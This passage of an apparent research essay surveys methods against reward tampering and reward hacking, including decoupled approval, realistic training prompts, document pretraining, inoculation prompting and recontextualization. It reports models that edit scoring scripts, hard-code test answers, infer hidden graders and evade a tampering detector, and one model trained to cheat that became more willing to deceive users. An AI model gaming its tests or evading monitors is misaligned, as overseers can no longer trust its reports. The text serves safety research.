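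In a small simulation, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent always chose a state where its sensor falsely reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states where the sensor was intact. The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and it requires B and C to agree whenever the sensor is intact. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee this agreement. The method would also be hard to apply to a language model, which has no separate B and C for developers to compare.

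The agent in this design has to predict its reward to check whether an action is permitted, so the design does not keep reward out of its view. An agent can therefore represent its reward in detail and still have no reason to tamper with it.

### Scoring an action the model did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) changes policy-gradient training in two ways. First, a supervisor scores how desirable an action is, including its long-term effects, so the algorithm only needs to consider the immediate score. Second, the policy samples two actions independently in each situation. The agent carries out one, the supervisor scores the other, and the update applies to the scored action.

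Suppose the coding model can either fix a bug or edit the scoring script to add 10 points to the next score, whatever that score is for. The supervisor gives a score of 1 for fixing the bug and 0 for editing the script, and the model currently chooses each half the time.

| Action the model carries out | Recorded score for fixing the bug | Recorded score for editing the script |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug | 1 | 0 |
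| Edits the script | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

Ordinary training scores only the action the model carries out, so fixing the bug earns 1, editing the script earns 10, and training favours the edit. With decoupled approval, all four combinations of action carried out and action scored are equally likely. The 10 extra points from editing the script therefore raise both actions' average scores by 5, to 6 for fixing the bug and 5 for editing the script, and fixing the bug keeps the 1-point lead it would have without tampering. With a learning rate of 1, the expected update towards fixing the bug is 0.5 × (6 − 5.5) = +0.25, compared with 0.5 × (1 − 5.5) = −2.25 in ordinary training.

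The same cancellation happens whenever tampering adds an amount c that doesn't depend on which action the supervisor is scoring. If k is the scored action, the tampering contributes

E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

to the average update. The second factor is always zero, because probabilities add up to 1 and so cannot all rise together.

The proof fails if tampering raises the score for tampering more than the scores for other actions. Suppose the edited script adds 10 points only when the supervisor is scoring a script edit. If the model edits the script with probability p, the average score for an edit is 10p, compared with 1 for fixing the bug. Training still favours the fix as long as p is below 10%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupled approval may work for this kind of reason even when the conditions of their proof aren't met.

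They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples for reward. The feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. *REALab*, the paper that introduced this test platform, warns that methods that work there may fail in the real world, partly because the blocks are less closely connected to the task than human supervisors would be.

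| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from approval alone. An agent that considers only its immediate score gains nothing by creating a chance to tamper later, and Uesato and colleagues saw such agents tamper only when they came across the blocks on their way to apples. Decoupling cut the rate to 6%, the same as for an agent with nothing to gain from tampering, so the remaining tampering is probably accidental. The detector worked on an agent it had not been trained on, but an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46%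 of episodes.

The approval scores in this experiment came from a network trained on the true rewards. People would be less accurate, and they would have to judge actions whose results they never see. With a language model, a proposed patch is also text that a reviewer reads, so the model can use it to flatter or mislead the reviewer even if nobody ever runs it. Decoupling does not remove what the model gains by doing this. The method therefore protects more against tampering than against reward-seeking.

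### Making training look like ordinary use

When Anthropic edited training prompts to resemble deployment, Claude Mythos 5 showed fewer of the presentation habits that training had rewarded, but only modestly less grader awareness. The edits made the user's request more realistic and swapped in parts of the software that surrounds Claude in real use. They also lowered the model's training reward. Because the model had already learned these habits, the experiment cannot show whether a model trained on realistic prompts from the start would develop less grader awareness.

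A capable model may infer a hidden grader from clues that are hard to remove. Training tasks tend to be self-contained, with a clear end point and answers that someone can check. Suppose the model starts with even odds that a task is graded, then notices six independent clues, each twice as likely in a graded task as in an ungraded one. The odds rise to 2⁶, or 64, to 1, a probability of about 98%. If developers remove three of the clues, the odds are still 8 to 1, or about 89%.

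Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its safety tests. It built some scenarios from records of real coding sessions, and linear probes found about as much evaluation awareness in these as in the real sessions. But NLAs found markedly more in the scenarios, and the model itself rated the scenarios as markedly more likely to be tests.

Realistic training prompts help good habits carry over to deployment, but they could also help bad habits carry over. According to the split-personas account, a model that learns to cheat on distinctive training tasks may remain honest elsewhere. If those tasks looked like ordinary requests and their graders were faulty, the cheating would be more likely to spread to ordinary requests.

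### Changing what the model has read

Developers can also try to change a model's expectations about reward before reinforcement learning. Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary experiments at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, which involved training on two sets of invented documents. One set describes a Claude that is driven to maximise reward and often exploits flaws in its tasks. The other describes a Claude that follows the user's intent and never exploits such flaws. Neither set includes examples of a model exploiting flaws.

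The researchers trained several models on each set and gave them tasks that tempted them to cut corners. These are the results for the model they call XL:

| Documents | Exploited the task | Reasoned about seeking reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Claude often exploits its tasks | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Claude never exploits its tasks | 3.5% | 2.2% |

The documents about a well-behaved Claude made exploitation rarer, but they also made the model reason about reward roughly four times as often. Some of them explained that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. A model that acted on this reasoning would behave well to get reward, and might stop if it found a grader that rewarded something else.

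Later training to be helpful, honest and harmless removed the most harmful effects and weakened the others. But the text a model was trained on may still affect what it learns from later rewards, even if its behaviour looks normal before then. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained models on documents and then on examples of helpful answers, after which the models showed very little reward-seeking. Reinforcement learning that encouraged exploitation then made all of them exploit more, and those that had read about a reward-driven Claude became substantially more reward-seeking than the others.

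*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests how the text used in pretraining affects a model's alignment. A model trained on unfiltered text gave misaligned answers to 45% of one set of questions. Adding invented documents about AI systems that behave well reduced this to 9%, though the documents made up only about 1% of the training text. Adding documents about misaligned AI systems instead raised it to 51%. Removing text about AI also reduced misalignment, but by far less than adding the documents about well-behaved systems. These figures measure misaligned answers in general, so they don't show whether the models would seek reward less in training.

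Filtering comes closest to keeping reward out of a model's view, but a coding model still needs to know what tests are and why programs fail them. A capable model could work out from this that something scores its own code.

### Asking for the exploit

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training prompts that explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove it when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate this by training GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model picked up both habits. When every training prompt also told it to speak Spanish, the model often used capitals but still answered in English after the instruction was removed.

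The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. Under the softmax formula for a single choice, when a model is trained to imitate an answer to which it already gives probability p, training pushes up that answer's logit in proportion to 1 − p. If the coding model would hard-code an answer only 1% of the time, 1 − p is 0.99. If an instruction to hard-code raises that rate to 80%, 1 − p falls to 0.20, and the model can learn to associate some of the change with the instruction.

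In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to cheating on code. They trained the small model Qwen-2-7B entirely on solutions that hard-code the expected answer to a visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the trained model wrote correct solutions more often than before training. The model could still learn to follow instructions and write proper Python from the cheating examples. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use C#, worked much worse, so merely changing the prompt between training and use does not explain the benefit.

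Instructions that bring out a behaviour more strongly before training generally suppress it better afterwards. The correlation was 0.57 for cheating by another model, Mixtral, 0.57 for agreeing with users' mistakes, 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. This fits Tan and colleagues' explanation. The results for Qwen fit it less well, because none of the instructions made the untrained Qwen cheat, yet they still made it less likely to learn to cheat. The method is also sensitive to wording, as telling a model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

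Both papers studied imitation of fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the aim is usually to stop cheating from leading to wider misbehaviour, not to prevent the cheating. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. By the end, it cheated almost every time and had become more willing to deceive users, help with harmful requests and frame a colleague. When the prompt said that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues had earlier found the same effect in Anthropic's coding environments, but Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit with the models they tested.

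### Why documents did not replace the instruction

Developers can't always control the prompts in later training, so Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could teach a model the same message in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model seemed to accept this view, as it defended it in debates and judged its own cheating more favourably.

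Reinforcement learning then made it more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents. Its average misalignment score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without documents or an inoculation prompt. It also learned to cheat sooner. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an association from pretraining between reward hacking and bad behaviour, instead of replacing it.

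In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents that described reward hackers as preferring to judge actions by their consequences. A model that read these and then learned to cheat did give more answers that judged actions this way, while a model that only learned to cheat did not. Documents can therefore shape what a model learns from later rewards, but they conclude that forming a new association is easier than undoing an old one. This result also matters for filtering and for documents about well-behaved AI systems, because a model can pass tests of what it believes and still respond badly to later training.

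### Triggers left behind by inoculation

An inoculated model may still show the unwanted behaviour when a prompt resembles the inoculation. Tan and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, which normally makes them misbehave in unrelated conversations. Adding an instruction during training that described the assistant as malicious largely prevented this. But the inoculated models could still misbehave widely when a later prompt contained the sentence "You write insecure code", which had not appeared in training and asks only for insecure code.

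*Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. A coding model trained with inoculation prompts that tell it to pass the tests by any means might behave well in most conversations, then cheat when a user writes "just get the tests to pass". Developers who tested it only with neutral prompts would miss the cheating.

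The instruction can also fail to bring out the behaviour, especially if the model refuses harmful requests. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the original prompts often failed in this way, so the researchers tried ten new versions and chose one that told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". In reinforcement learning, an instruction that works creates a different problem, because the model cheats more during its attempts and so learns to cheat faster.

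Recontextualization could avoid this last problem. The model makes its attempts under one prompt, and developers train it on those attempts under another. Wichers and colleagues suggest a version in which the coding model would write its patch in response to an ordinary request to fix a bug, then be trained as if it had been told to cheat. The model would not cheat more while working, and training would reinforce any cheating mainly as obedience to that instruction.

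### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* uses recontextualization in the harmful direction. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each had one incorrect test. They instructed it to pass the tests, even by writing special cases for incorrect ones, and told it that it would not be rewarded otherwise. With this instruction, the model cheated 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten attempts at each problem, kept only honest solutions, and trained the model on 146 of these with the instruction removed.

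This is close to the procedure Turner suggested for deliberately building a reward optimizer, except that every final answer was honest. Even so, the trained model cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind. Training on honest solutions with the instruction left in place made it cheat less.

The written reasoning offers an explanation. It mentioned the tests in about half of the honest attempts, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified one as wrong in 20%. In one attempt, the model considered building a workaround for the incorrect results, then decided to write the correct logic first. Training on such an attempt strengthens the honest answer, but it also strengthens the habit of considering a workaround under a prompt that no longer suggests one.

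Training on the same solutions made GPT-4o cheat more, but it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheat less. Those two still cheated more than if the instruction had been left in. This pattern makes sense if the solutions teach a model both to think about cheating and to decide against it, because a model that already thinks about cheating would mainly learn to decide against it.

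Turner thinks the experiment supports the view that reward strengthens the computations behind an action. A commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* distinguished the claim that training on written reasoning makes that reasoning more common from the claim that rewarding an answer strengthens whatever hidden computation produced it. The experiment supports the first claim but does not test the second, because the reasoning was part of the text the model learned to write. Training on the answers alone would help separate the two, and the researchers agreed that this would be worth doing.

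### Concealment compared with openness

In the earlier example, a faulty test passes only if the code gives a wrong answer. If developers conceal the grading, the prompt asks only for a working program. A model that guesses what the test expects then gets more reward than one that does what the user asked, so training rewards the model for suspecting a hidden grader and prioritizing it over the user. If the prompt instead says that passing the test is the only goal, the wrong answer is what the user asked for, so training still rewards that answer but doesn't reward disobeying the user.

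The perfect-labels experiment suggests that concealing even a sound grader could be harmful. If the model infers a grader from the remaining clues and reasons about it before giving an honest answer, training strengthens this reasoning under prompts that look like ordinary use. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment used an explicit instruction to make the model think about cheating, and realistic prompts might make it think about graders less often. Whether concealment helps overall depends on how much it reduces this reasoning, and Anthropic's edits reduced grader awareness only modestly.

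For language models trained with graders that developers know to be faulty, the evidence favours telling the model about the grader rather than keeping reward out of view. Inoculation, which takes this approach, limited wider misbehaviour in two sets of reinforcement learning experiments but not in a third. Its benefit seems to come from changing what an exploit means to the model. No comparable experiment has trained a model with concealed grading and measured the result. The studies of inoculation measured cheating and misalignment, but not whether the model had become less inclined to follow its grader. Højmark and colleagues' contrastive test of beliefs could measure that inclination directly.

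Inoculation also requires developers to anticipate the exploit, at least in general terms. If they know of no flaw in the grader, telling the model to exploit it would teach the model to look for one. Realistic prompts are a better choice in that case, because good habits learned from a sound grader are more likely to carry over to real use. Neither method prevents a model from gaining reward by altering the scoring process. To prevent this, developers would need to separate the scores from the model's actions, as decoupled approval does, or keep the scoring process out of the model's reach.
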